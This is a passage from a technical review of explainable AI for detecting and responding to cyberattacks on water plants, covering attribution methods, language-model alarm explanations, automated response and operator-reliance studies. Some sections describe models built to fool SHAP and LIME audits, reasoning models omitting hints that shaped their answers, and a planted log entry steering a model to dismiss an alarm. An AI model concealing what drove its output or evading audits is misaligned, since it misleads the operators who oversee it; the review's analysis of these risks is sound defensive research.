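LEMNA would rank an actuator with a continuous range, such as a valve that can be 40% open, about second out of 50, but an on-off pump about 15th. This is probably because the methods treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. On-off pumps are very common in water plants, so this weakness affects the sites that most need help.

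Small manipulations were harder to trace than large ones for every method. Attacks on several components at once were also harder to trace, at least for LEMNA, whose AvgRank rose from 0.070 for single targets to 0.252 for multiple targets.

An attacker who changes a sensor value slowly can delay detection and make explanations less accurate. A test in the simulated plant compared a sudden false value with a slow drift to the same value. Only five of the sensor manipulations were detected by all three neural networks in every version, so the sample is tiny. With the slow drift, the convolutional network's average delay before the alarm rose from 200 to 1,232 seconds. LEMNA's ranking score, where lower is better, rose from 0.117 to 0.551, slightly worse than a random order. The error ranking, a cruder method, was much harder to mislead, and its score rose from 0.075 to 0.147.

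Since each method had different weaknesses, Fung and colleagues combined them. For a sensor, they added the normalised scores from the error ranking, the saliency map and LEMNA. For an actuator, they gave more weight to the two attribution methods:

score = error + *β* × (saliency + LEMNA)

This combination had the lowest AvgRank at most points in time, even when the start of the attack was unknown. It did best with the weight *β* set to 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose these settings on the same attacks they used for scoring, so the benefit might be smaller at a new plant. The exact value of *β* does not seem critical, because the best value lay between 1.5 and 3.25 for every dataset and both ways of timing the attribution. An operator can usually wait half a minute for a better list, but software that closes a valve at the first alarm would act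 before the list was ready.

### A 2025 method for water systems

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, tried to bring out the interactions between components that SHAP and LEMNA scores hide. Their method fits a simpler model to altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but adds a term for each pair of components:

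*ŷ* = *b* + Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ*ᵢ*₍*ᵢ*₎₍*<ⱼ*₎ ⟨*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*⟩ *xᵢxⱼ*

The last sum includes every pair of components *i* and *j* once. SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators, which form 1,275 pairs, too many to fit a separate interaction strength for each from a limited number of copies. The method instead gives each component a list of ten numbers, *v*, and calculates a pair's interaction strength by multiplying its two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This technique, the factorization machine, comes from recommendation systems.

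One SWaT attack manipulated two chemical sensors, AIT402 and AIT502. The method gave both high scores and showed a strong interaction between them. It also gave a high score to FIT201, a flow meter the attacker had not touched.

The overall results are mixed. Avdalović and colleagues used an LSTM detector and averaged the scores over the 50 time steps after each alarm:

| Method | AvgRank, all SWaT attacks | AvgRank, SWaT attacks on several components | AvgRank, WADI |
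|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine (better version in each column) | 0.338 | 0.154 | 0.122 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.189 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.117 |
| LIME | 0.359 | 0.171 | 0.366 |

For attacks on several components, the new method would put a manipulated component in about eighth place out of 51, compared with tenth for SHAP. Over all SWaT attacks, it did worse than SHAP and LEMNA. The claimed improvement of about 20% applies only to the attacks on several components, and the detector caught only eight of those. The comparison also leaves out the error ranking, which a year earlier had beaten both SHAP and LEMNA at the moment of detection.

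This is also the closest to a replication of the 2024 test, since it reuses the same detector design and measure. It confirms that SHAP and LEMNA locate attacks on SWaT poorly, ranking the right component first only about 6% of the time. On WADI, SHAP ranked it first 71% of the time. A vendor's success rate at one plant is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both handle water. Contrary to the 2024 result, every method did better on SWaT attacks with several targets than on SWaT attacks overall, but there were only eight such attacks, so this may be chance.

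### Other work from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods change what SHAP compares. *ShaTS* (2025) treats all the readings of one sensor in a time window as a single player in the Shapley calculation. On SWaT this reduced 690 inputs (69 columns of data over ten time steps) to 44 groups, and each score refers to a physical component. The detector in this study learned from labelled attacks, and its training and test data came from alternating stretches of the same recording. It had therefore probably trained on other parts of the attacks it was tested on, which would not be possible for a plant's first attack.

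*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests a sensor's contribution by replacing its readings with readings from normal periods when the rest of the plant was in a similar state. This is meant to avoid impossible combinations, such as a running pump with no flow. On SWaT, the better version of the method placed 54% of the manipulated components in the top three, averaged over attacks, compared with 39% for ShaTS and 5.5% for ordinary Kernel SHAP. The method took about 22 seconds per explanation, only slightly longer than Kernel SHAP.

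This is an improvement, but the method still failed to put any manipulated component in the top three for 14 of the 36 attacks. Its results varied even between attacks on the same sensor, AIT504, which received 92.5% of the total score in one attack but missed the top three in another. Longer time windows also made the method worse, with the share in the top three falling from 59% with five time steps to 29% with 500. This fits the earlier finding that the aftermath of an attack obscures its source.

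Knowing when an attack began may still not be enough to find its cause. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (Muhammad, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cause may never look abnormal. An attacker can hold a valve in a position that is normal at other times, or a controller can compensate for a biased sensor so that its reading stays near the target. The visible anomalies are then all effects. On industrial data, including SWaT and WADI, a statistical ranking of every sensor misplaced the true cause 79% to 100% of the time, even though the researchers split the data at the labelled start of each fault.

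Software can fail to identify the true cause in two ways. It can leave the cause off its shortlist, or include it but rank it too low. A shortlist of the 15 signals that had risen furthest above normal contained the cause in 35% to 64% of industrial cases. In cloud software, where a faulty service usually shows up in its own measurements, the figure was 98% to 100%. Adding signals that had changed early or switched state raised the industrial figure to 63–67%. A language model then reordered the shortlist. When the cause was on the list and the model had a short description of the plant, it beat the best alternative by 7 to 18 percentage points. In around a third of cases the cause was not on the list, so reordering could not help.

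Muhammad and colleagues also found that methods that learn a graph of causes and effects never clearly beat the best statistical ranking. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* reports far better results for such a graph, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.837. This measure averages scores of 1 when the true cause is ranked first, ½ when it is second, ⅓ when it is third and so on, so the true cause must have ranked first at least two thirds of the time.

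The paper's example gives reason for caution about that figure. In "SWaT Attack 1", the framework names the level sensor LIT101 as the cause and the valve MV101 as a component affected downstream. Mishra and colleagues, however, list MV101 as the manipulated component in attack 1. Studies do not always number the SWaT attacks the same way, but if these two attacks are the same, the framework named an effect as the cause and the paper counted that as a success.

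The Shapley value itself causes part of the problem. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied two sensors whose readings depend on each other, only one of them faulty. In some cases, as the fault grew, the probability that a Shapley test also flagged the healthy sensor approached one.

An invented example gives an idea of how a healthy sensor attracts blame. Two level sensors in one tank normally agree, and an attacker falsifies the second. Suppose the anomaly score is 0 if the model knows neither reading or only the first, 0.2 if it knows only the second, and 1 if it knows both and sees that they disagree. The Shapley values are

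*φ*(healthy) = ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4

*φ*(falsified) = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.6

The healthy sensor gets 40% of the blame because the disagreement involves both sensors. Blum and colleagues found that a test using a single term of the Shapley formula flagged the healthy sensor much less often in these cases. When the sensors were independent, this simpler test was as accurate as the full one. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, later proved that combining the two tests is strictly better in some cases with dependent sensors.

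Correctly locating an anomaly does not show whether the reading is false or the process has really changed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) presents a method that tries to distinguish the two and reports strong results on synthetic and real data. The distinction would help an operator decide whether to distrust a gauge or stop a pump. It is harder to make in a control loop, because the controller acts on a false reading and soon changes the process too.

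### How attackers can distort explanations

All these tests assume that the attacker is trying to harm the plant or avoid detection, but an attacker could also try to mislead whoever reads the explanation. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on an industrial system that produces a misleading SHAP chart, so that the operator blames one noisy sensor and overlooks the real problem. The paper leaves this scenario to future research, but there is experimental evidence that the components of such an attack exist.

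A model can be built to mislead SHAP and LIME. Both methods test a model with artificial inputs, and the model can be built to detect these and respond to them differently. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with biased models that looked harmless under both methods, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. This requires control over the model, so the threat to a utility would come from a dishonest supplier or someone who had tampered with the product.

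In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) changed network records to make a neural network misclassify them, then corrected any values that broke the rules of the network protocol. They compared the attributions before and after these changes on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of scores. The most stable of the eight attribution methods averaged 0.452.

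An explanation should change when its input does, so that number does not prove that the explanations became wrong. The attacks targeted detection, and any effect on the explanations was a by-product. Attacks on the explanations themselves, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues left to future work, could well do more damage.

As a defence, they propose that explanation methods test the model only with inputs that obey the protocol's rules. For example, an average packet size cannot exceed the maximum. They prove that if two models respond identically to all valid inputs, a method restricted to these inputs will explain both identically. A model built to mislead could then no longer do so through its responses to impossible inputs. The guarantee covers only the rules that have been specified, and an input can obey all of them and still be unrealistic.

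In practice the restriction had mixed effects. With it, LIME ranked an input altered by an attack among its top three 38% of the time, up from 20%. But the restricted versions of LIME and SHAP were less stable under attack than the ordinary ones. In six settings, ordinary LIME had picked exactly the same top inputs on every run, but the restricted version's picks overlapped by only 57.5% on average, which cast doubt on the reassuring result from ordinary LIME.

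*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) uses SHAP scores to catch altered inputs that get past the detector. A second model can flag such an input if its pattern of scores is unusual. An attacker who could also control the scores would presumably get past both models.

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* suggests moving towards interpretable detectors, which avoid part of the problem. If a readable equation raises the alarm, an attacker has no separate explanation method to deceive, but can still falsify the readings that the equation uses.

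## Language-model explanations and automated response

An operator can use a detector's scores to decide which component to check. A written explanation can also include a possible cause and next steps, so several research prototypes add a language model to an existing detector. The detector usually raises the alarm without the language model, which then turns the scores into text using documents about the plant and descriptions of known attacks. The text can repeat any error in the scores, and the language model can introduce new errors.

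### From an alarm to a paragraph

Dutta (2025), in *AXIS*, a master's dissertation at the University of Glasgow, describes one such system for the SWaT testbed. One of the SWaT attacks manipulated MV101, the motorised valve that lets raw water into the first tank, and made the tank overflow. AXIS handles an alarm like this in five steps:

1. The detector, a neural network trained on normal operation, raises the alarm. AXIS ranks the components with the combined score that Fung and colleagues proposed, and MV101 comes first.
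2. AXIS compares the valve's data during the alarm with its normal data and records the size and direction of the change.
3. It looks up MV101 in a library of 230 documents. These cover the plant's components, their connections and all 83 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used against control systems.
4. A language model reads the documents about the valve and picks the three attacker goals from the catalogue that fit best. AXIS then retrieves techniques that serve those goals.
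5. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini receives all of this and writes two or three sentences each on what happened, the possible causes, the likely effects and what to do.

For MV101, the full version of AXIS generated a warning that a valve left open could overfill the tank and cause a flood, which is what the attack did. A simpler version, without the filtered search or step 4, generated a warning of "overfilling or underfilling", which is little help in deciding whether to close the valve. The full version took 16 seconds on average and cost less than a tenth of a US cent per alarm.

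Step 4 of the prompts asks for three attacker goals and step 5 asks for causes from the attack catalogue, but neither lets the model answer that nobody has attacked the plant. This weakness matters more than speed or cost. The model would probably list attack techniques for a false alarm or a worn valve too, so the prompts tend to make real and false alarms look alike.

*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns how each sensor normally behaves under each combination of pump and valve positions. One language model describes each normal pattern, such as a steadily rising level, in a sentence. When a reading breaks the pattern, a second language model describes the mismatch and suggests causes and checks. Operators can compare this kind of text with what they know about the plant.

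### How Dutta tested AXIS

Dutta evaluated the text on eight SWaT attacks, all of which the attribution step had traced to the right component. The scores run from 0 (wrong or invented) to 2 (relevant and explicit):

| Criterion | Simpler version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| What the component does | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Physical impact | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Attack technique | 0.75 | 1.88 |

Three quarters of the improvement is in naming the attack technique, which is more useful to an analyst than to an operator. The full version described the physical impact explicitly and correctly for only three of the eight attacks, and got it wrong for one. Even the score for attack techniques may be too high. Dutta notes that the attacks on the testbed worked by "Modify Parameter", so a program that gave this answer for every alarm might also have scored well. The dissertation does not identify who did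 the scoring.

Six people with little or no experience of control systems or security then rated three alarms. Each person saw one alarm with only the attribution and a plant diagram, one with the simpler text added, and one with the full text added. On a five-point scale, average confidence in understanding the problem was 3.0 with the attribution alone and 4.5 with the full text. The full text scored 5.0 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.5 for the simpler text. Dutta attributes this gap to invented attack techniques in the simpler text, but people without a security background would be unlikely to notice a wrong catalogue number.

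All three alarms were real and correctly attributed, so nobody had a reason to overrule the system. The study measured trust, so a system that made people trust every explanation equally would have scored just as well.

Dutta also tested an attack for which the attribution was wrong. The attacker manipulated two chemical sensors, AIT402 and AIT502, raising their readings by 80% and 87%. The attribution step instead picked AIT201, a conductivity sensor whose reading had fallen by 0.01%. The language model then described "a minor disturbance affecting the conductivity measurement" and warned that it could lead to wrong control actions. An operator who believed this would have checked the wrong sensor while the attack continued.

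When Dutta supplied the top three components instead of one, the model correctly treated the small change as unimportant and focused on the two large ones. This improvement is easy to make, but it works only if the true cause is among the three. Dutta's eight successes came from a dataset with 36 attacks, and the attribution tests described earlier suggest that wrong inputs would be common in practice.

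### Summary, story or account of the model's own reasoning

An explanation written by a language model can contain three kinds of statement, each needing a different check. The first summarises evidence that the detector computed, such as "The level reads 0.60 m but should be about 0.76 m". The second is a plausible story that goes beyond that evidence, such as "An intruder is falsifying the reading to flood the tank", when the detector computed nothing about intruders. The third is an account of the model's own reasoning, such as "I recommended isolating the controller because the laptop was unfamiliar", which makes sense only if the language model made the recommendation. AXIS mixes the first two kinds in the same paragraph without labelling them.

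Summaries are the easiest to check, and the best models are now good at them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models turn SHAP scores into prose for 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. They then checked how often the text correctly said whether each of the three main factors had counted for or against the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time, but gpt-4o-mini, the model used in AXIS, only 71.2%.

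In 86% of these errors, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, SHAP scored one to five years of work experience as favourable to employees, but gpt-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. When all three main factors were favourable, some models invented a problem to justify the result.

If the same thing happened with a security alarm, a normal inflow reading that had counted against an attack might appear in the text as another sign of one, and the analyst would lose the evidence needed to overrule the alarm. The 71% does not apply directly to AXIS, which gives its model the size and direction of a change in the plant instead of signed SHAP scores. But it is a reason to be careful with small models, which a utility may prefer to keep plant data on its own computers.

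Software can catch many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes the explanation and a second extracts its values, directions and order of importance, compares them with the SHAP table and sends corrections back to the first. This makes the text match the table, but the table can still identify the wrong sensor.

*DISSOLVR* (2026), a study of chemical solubility, tests whether a language model's explanations depend on the evidence. The researchers replaced the trained prediction model with an untrained one and kept the language model's instructions the same. The explanations changed a great deal, so the language model was not just repeating general chemistry. But it also wrote explanations for the untrained model's predictions, which is a good reason not to judge a detector by how well its explanations read.

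A language model's explanation of a cause can't be checked against a table. It may be a good hypothesis, and a stronger model with better plant documents will probably write better ones, but only an investigation can show whether it is true. The most useful explanations therefore include a check that could prove them wrong, such as inspecting a valve or asking whether a contractor is on site.

The evidence on models' accounts of their own reasoning is mixed. Researchers have planted hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's test of 12 open-weight models, *Lie to Me* (2026), in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Reasoning models do better than other models but are "far from perfect", according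 to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something more practical, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If *A* is the observer's accuracy, their measure is

gain = (*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in an observer's accuracy that was achieved, so a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30% (9 of 30 percentage points). Across 18 models, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. The observers were also language models, and the tasks included medical and business decisions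 but no security alarms.

These results are compatible, because an explanation can help in ordinary cases and still omit a hint that determined the model's output in an unusual one. Unusual cases matter more in security, since an attacker may be able to plant the hint. For example, if an attacker added a log entry listing a controller as under maintenance, the model might dismiss an alarm about that controller without mentioning the entry.

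*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests a useful test, in which a reasoning step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. For example, an engineer could change "the pump is running" to "the pump is off" in the model's reasoning. If the model still recommended the same action when the pump's state should matter, its statement about the pump would have had no effect on the recommendation.

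### What an explanation of an action must contain

An explanation of an action has to cover its effect on the physical process, the rejected options and how to undo the action, as well as the evidence for the alarm.

The tank example shows why. The pump is running, the level reading is stuck at 0.60 m, and the true level is about 0.76 m and rising by 0.01 m per step. The brim is at 1.00 m, so the tank will overflow in 24 steps, or four minutes if each step takes ten seconds. The software suspects that someone has compromised the tank's controller and proposes to isolate it from the network. A complete explanation might look like this:

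| Part | What the operator would see |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Level reads 0.60 m, expected 0.76 m. An unfamiliar laptop sent commands to the controller three minutes ago |
| Action | Block all network traffic to and from the controller |
| Expected effect | Cuts off the laptop, but also the control room's remote stop. The controller keeps its last reading, so the pump stays on and the tank overflows in about four minutes |
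| Options rejected | Block only the laptop: the intruder may have another way in. Stop the pump first, then isolate: takes 40 seconds longer |
| How to undo it | Remove the block, which takes one minute, after comparing the controller's program with a clean copy. Until then, someone has to run the pump by hand |

The alarm is real and the evidence is correct, but the proposed action would help flood the site. An operator who saw only the first two rows might well approve it. With the rest of the table, the operator can see that stopping the pump first is better, because 40 seconds is a small part of the four minutes available.

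The expected effect depends on what the controller does when it loses contact with a sensor. Some controllers keep the last reading, and others stop the pump. Neither the alarm nor the network data includes this detail, so the software can only make the right prediction if an engineer has recorded it. Without that record, a language model could still describe the effect confidently.

The rejected options also have to come from a comparison the software made when choosing. If a language model adds them afterwards, they are another plausible story. This is easier to get right when the software chooses from a short list of actions and estimates the negative effects of each.

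Undoing an automated action can be hard. Removing the block takes a minute, but it doesn't recover the spilled water and may let the intruder back in. If the checks take days, the plant has to run without the controller. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

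### How the need changes with the degree of automation

If the software only raises alerts, the operator in this case needs the first row of the table and the time left before the tank overflows. They can work out the response themselves, and the software takes no action on the controller in the meantime.

If the software recommends isolation, it should also show the expected effect and the alternatives. The operator still carries out the action, so they have another chance to notice a problem. For instance, they may realise that they are about to lose the remote stop.

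When one click sends a prepared command, that chance largely disappears. The screen should show exactly what the command will block, with the effect on the pump at the top. The explanation can also go out of date while someone reads it. After 80 seconds, the true level would be 0.84 m and the time left would have fallen from 240 to 160 seconds. The software should update the figures and cancel the request if the action is no longer safe.

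With a veto, the software acts unless the operator stops it. If the operator is away from the screen during a 60-second countdown, the software isolates the controller with the pump still running. An explanation can't prevent that if nobody is there to read it, so engineers would have to set the conditions for isolation in advance. They might allow it only when the pump is off or when a float switch can stop the pump independently of the controller. Once the software has acted, the operator mainly needs to know what it did, what the pump is doing now and how to reverse the action.

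The argument for accepting these risks is that automated response is faster. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in an isolated Booz Allen laboratory got from a breach at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. A team that reviews alerts once an hour would be too late. But 16 minutes is long enough for an operator on shift to read a short explanation and stop a pump, so this result supports faster alerts at staffed sites more than removing the operator's approval.

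### How researchers tested response prototypes

*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the prototype closest to the tank example. Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden built a software replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. They attacked it repeatedly over 14 days and used the traffic to train an agent. Every 30 seconds, the agent chooses whether to do nothing, reset one of the computers, reset one of the tank processes, or reset everything.

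The agent receives only six packet counts and uses them to estimate how far an intruder has got. It has no data on the water, so it cannot account for whether a tank is nearly full when it restarts the process. The best version performed almost as well as one with full knowledge of the network, but it relied on a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real plant would not have. The researchers plan to try it on an industrial testbed and have left operational safety to future work. Pogorelec points out that a utility could use the most explainable part on its own, by showing operators the estimated probability that an intruder has compromised each machine.

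Other response prototypes deal mainly with ordinary computer networks. *IRCopilot* (2025), an assistant for investigating and repairing compromised systems, solved most of the tasks in a set of online training challenges. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) presents an agent that turns logs and alerts into actions. In tests on recorded incident logs, the agent produced effective plans 23% faster than leading general-purpose models.

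*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) adds a useful safeguard by first testing the language model's commands on a virtual copy of the system. For the tank, the test would reveal the flood only if the copy included the pump and the water as well as the network.

Prototypes for triage have similar gaps. In *PROVEX*, Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) highlight the events on a computer that led to an alert, aiming to increase analysts' trust. They tested the system on a recorded attack from 2018 and have yet to build the full dashboard that analysts would use. They found that standard explanation methods could select different events after slight changes in the starting values, so they added a method that estimates the uncertainty of each selection. However, the final report omits those estimates, which would help an analyst decide how much weight to give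 the explanation.

None of these tests involved a working plant operator. Dutta's six raters were non-experts, and the dissertation calls for further work with specialists. Ndichu and colleagues found a similar gap in wider research on security alerts, with evidence from live operations in only a small part of their 87 core studies. For language-model tools, they recommend tests with people that measure the rate of invented claims, the change in investigation time and the analyst's workload. Researchers have begun to test such tools on people in experiments on conversational explanations, though with other systems.

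Researchers also seem more interested in automating responses than in helping people sort alerts. Of the papers covered by *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of security agents, 17% concern automated response and 2% concern alert triage. Triage is the safer place to start, because a mistake there usually wastes an analyst's time, while a mistaken response can stop a plant.

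### Use in working plants in 2026

No operator, official body or established news outlet seems to have published an account in 2026 of AI acting on its own against an attack in a working plant. Some utilities may already use such AI, since they have good reasons to keep their defences secret, but there is little public evidence that it works in OT.

The public discussion consists largely of general claims and advocacy. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, quotes security experts who expect AI to give defenders new capabilities. Bimonte (2026), in the opinion piece *From manual response to machine-speed defense*, urges public services to close the gap between seeing a threat and stopping it. A utility cannot learn from such statements how often the software isolates the wrong controller. It would need records of the actions a product has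 taken in live plants, including those that operators reversed.

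## Controlled experiments with operators and analysts

To test whether explanations help people overrule a wrong alarm, researchers have to include some wrong alarms, record what people decide, and have a comparison group that sees the same alarms without explanations. Most recent experiments on security alerts lack at least one of these, so experiments on loans and medical diagnoses can help check whether a result holds generally.

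### How researchers measure reliance

In the most informative design, participants judge each alert on their own, then see the AI's verdict and give a final answer. Without the first judgement, researchers can't tell whether the AI persuaded someone or the person already agreed with it. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), the first judgement also lets researchers work out the best result the person could have achieved by combining it with the AI's verdict.

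Suppose an analyst reviews 20 alerts, and the AI is right about 14 of them:

| AI's verdict | Analyst's first judgement | Alerts | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | Keeps all 9 answers |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Switches on 2, keeps 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | Switches on 2, keeps 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps both answers |

Researchers calculate five measures from counts like these:

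- Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct, here 13 of 20 (0.65).
- The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's verdict, here 15 of 20 (0.75).
- The switch fraction is how often the analyst adopts the AI's verdict after first disagreeing with it, here 4 times out of 9 (0.44).
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers only the alerts where the AI was right and the analyst was at first wrong. It is the share of these on which she switched, here 2 of 5 (0.40).
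- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers only the alerts where the AI was wrong and the analyst was at first right. It is the share of these on which she kept her answer, here 2 of 4 (0.50).

Someone with perfect appropriate reliance would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that both measures leave out alerts on which the person's first judgement matched the AI's verdict, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Errors shared by the person and the AI still matter in a plant. The analyst's RSR is 0.50, but she overruled only two of the AI's six wrong verdicts.

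RAIR and RSR also depend on very few decisions per person. If the analyst had kept one more correct answer, her RSR would have risen from 0.50 to 0.75.

### The drone study and its match with a loan study

For *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning and divided them evenly into three groups. Everyone checked the same 20 alerts from an intrusion detector for drones. The researchers chose 14 alerts that the detector had classified correctly and six that it had classified incorrectly. Some of the errors had high confidence scores and some of the correct verdicts had low ones, so participants could not do well just by following the score.

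The first group saw only the verdict. The second had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals, plots of each input's overall effect on the model, and a tool for changing an input to see the effect on the verdict. The third group could get the same information by asking a chatbot based on the language model Llama 3.1.

The paper reports an accuracy of 0.62 without explanations, 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chatbot. The detector alone scored 0.70, so both groups with explanations did slightly better than they would have by accepting every verdict. Agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.86 with the dashboard and 0.89 with the chatbot, while RSR fell from 0.57 to 0.29 and 0.11. On these figures, explanations improved accuracy overall, but the fall in RSR means they also made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer.

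However, almost all of these figures also appear in an earlier experiment on loan applications, which He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* It had 306 participants in five groups, three of which correspond to the groups in the drone study. The last column gives *H*, the statistic of the Kruskal–Wallis test, which is larger when the groups differ more:

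| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Language-model chatbot | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, both studies | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 33.66 |
| Switching, both studies | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 19.14 |
| RAIR, both studies | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 11.01 |
| RSR, both studies | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 38.26 |
| Accuracy, drone study | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 9.09 |
| Accuracy, loan study | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 9.09 |

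All five test statistics are the same in the loan and drone papers, as are all 15 standard deviations and 13 of the 15 averages. The two averages that differ are the accuracy figures for the dashboard and the chatbot, and the drone paper's finding that explanations improved decisions depends on them. *H* for accuracy is the same in both papers even though these averages differ. It is not statistically significant with the loan study's five groups (*p* = .059), but it is with the drone study's three (*p* = .011).

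Two separate experiments would practically never produce such a match by chance. Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan study or comment on the match, and readers cannot tell from their paper how it arose.

The test statistics also fit the loan study better. For RSR, both papers report an *H* of 38.26. *H* equals the number of participants minus one, multiplied by the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. That share can be estimated roughly from the averages and standard deviations for RSR. With 57 people in three groups, it is about 19%, so *H* should be around 56 × 0.19, or 11. With the loan study's 306 people in five groups, it is about 12.5%, so *H* should be around 305 × 0.125, or 38.

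The drone paper reports an average agreement of 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.17, which is plausible only if scores were averaged over each person's alerts. Treating every alert as a separate participant could also produce a large *H*, but each answer would then count as 0 or 1 for agreement, and the standard deviation would be 0.44.

The drone results therefore cannot count as evidence about intrusion alerts unless the researchers publish supporting data. The loan figures are easier to check because He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) published the data as *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*.

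### How explanations led people to accept wrong advice

Most participants in the loan study were laypeople. Each judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The control group saw the advice without an explanation, so the comparison isolates the effect of explanations better than most comparisons do.

Agreement and accuracy together show how people treated right and wrong advice. Let *a* be the share of correct verdicts that people accepted and *r* the share of wrong verdicts that they rejected. If the AI is right 70% of the time, then

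agreement = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *r*)

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*r*

Adding the two equations gives *a*, and subtracting one from the other gives *r*:

*a* = (agreement + accuracy − 0.3) / 1.4

*r* = (0.3 + accuracy − agreement) / 0.6

For the dashboard in the loan study, *a* is (0.86 + 0.65 − 0.3) / 1.4, or 86%, and *r* is (0.3 + 0.65 − 0.86) / 0.6, or 15%. The calculation assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong verdict gets the right answer. This is true of the loans, because an applicant was either creditworthy or not. It may not be true of the drone alerts, because the detector distinguishes several types of attack and someone could replace one wrong type with another.

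| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language-model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: correct verdicts accepted | 76% | 86% | 87% |
| Loans: wrong verdicts caught | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| Drones, as reported: correct verdicts accepted | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Drones, as reported: wrong verdicts caught | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The drone figures have another problem. With two possible answers, people can normally catch a wrong verdict only if their first judgement was right and they keep it. The share of wrong verdicts caught should therefore roughly equal the share of those cases that people first judged correctly, multiplied by RSR. The loan study's figures imply that people in each group were initially right in 50% to 60% of the cases the AI got wrong. The drone study's figures for the chatbot imply an impossible 180% (0.20 / 0.11). The relationship need not hold exactly for per-person averages, and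 it would hold less closely if alerts had more than two possible answers, but the gap is large.

In the loan study, explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. The two effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out, so the groups did not differ significantly, and no group was as accurate as the AI alone. Participants also took longer with explanations, spending an average of 34 minutes on the study with the dashboard and 62 with the language-model chatbot, compared with 22 without explanations.

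Whether such a change helps depends on how often the AI is right. The dashboard raised acceptance of correct verdicts by about 11 percentage points and lowered the detection of wrong verdicts by 15 points. If people reacted the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy, the dashboard would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. For the language-model chatbot, the threshold would be about 67%.

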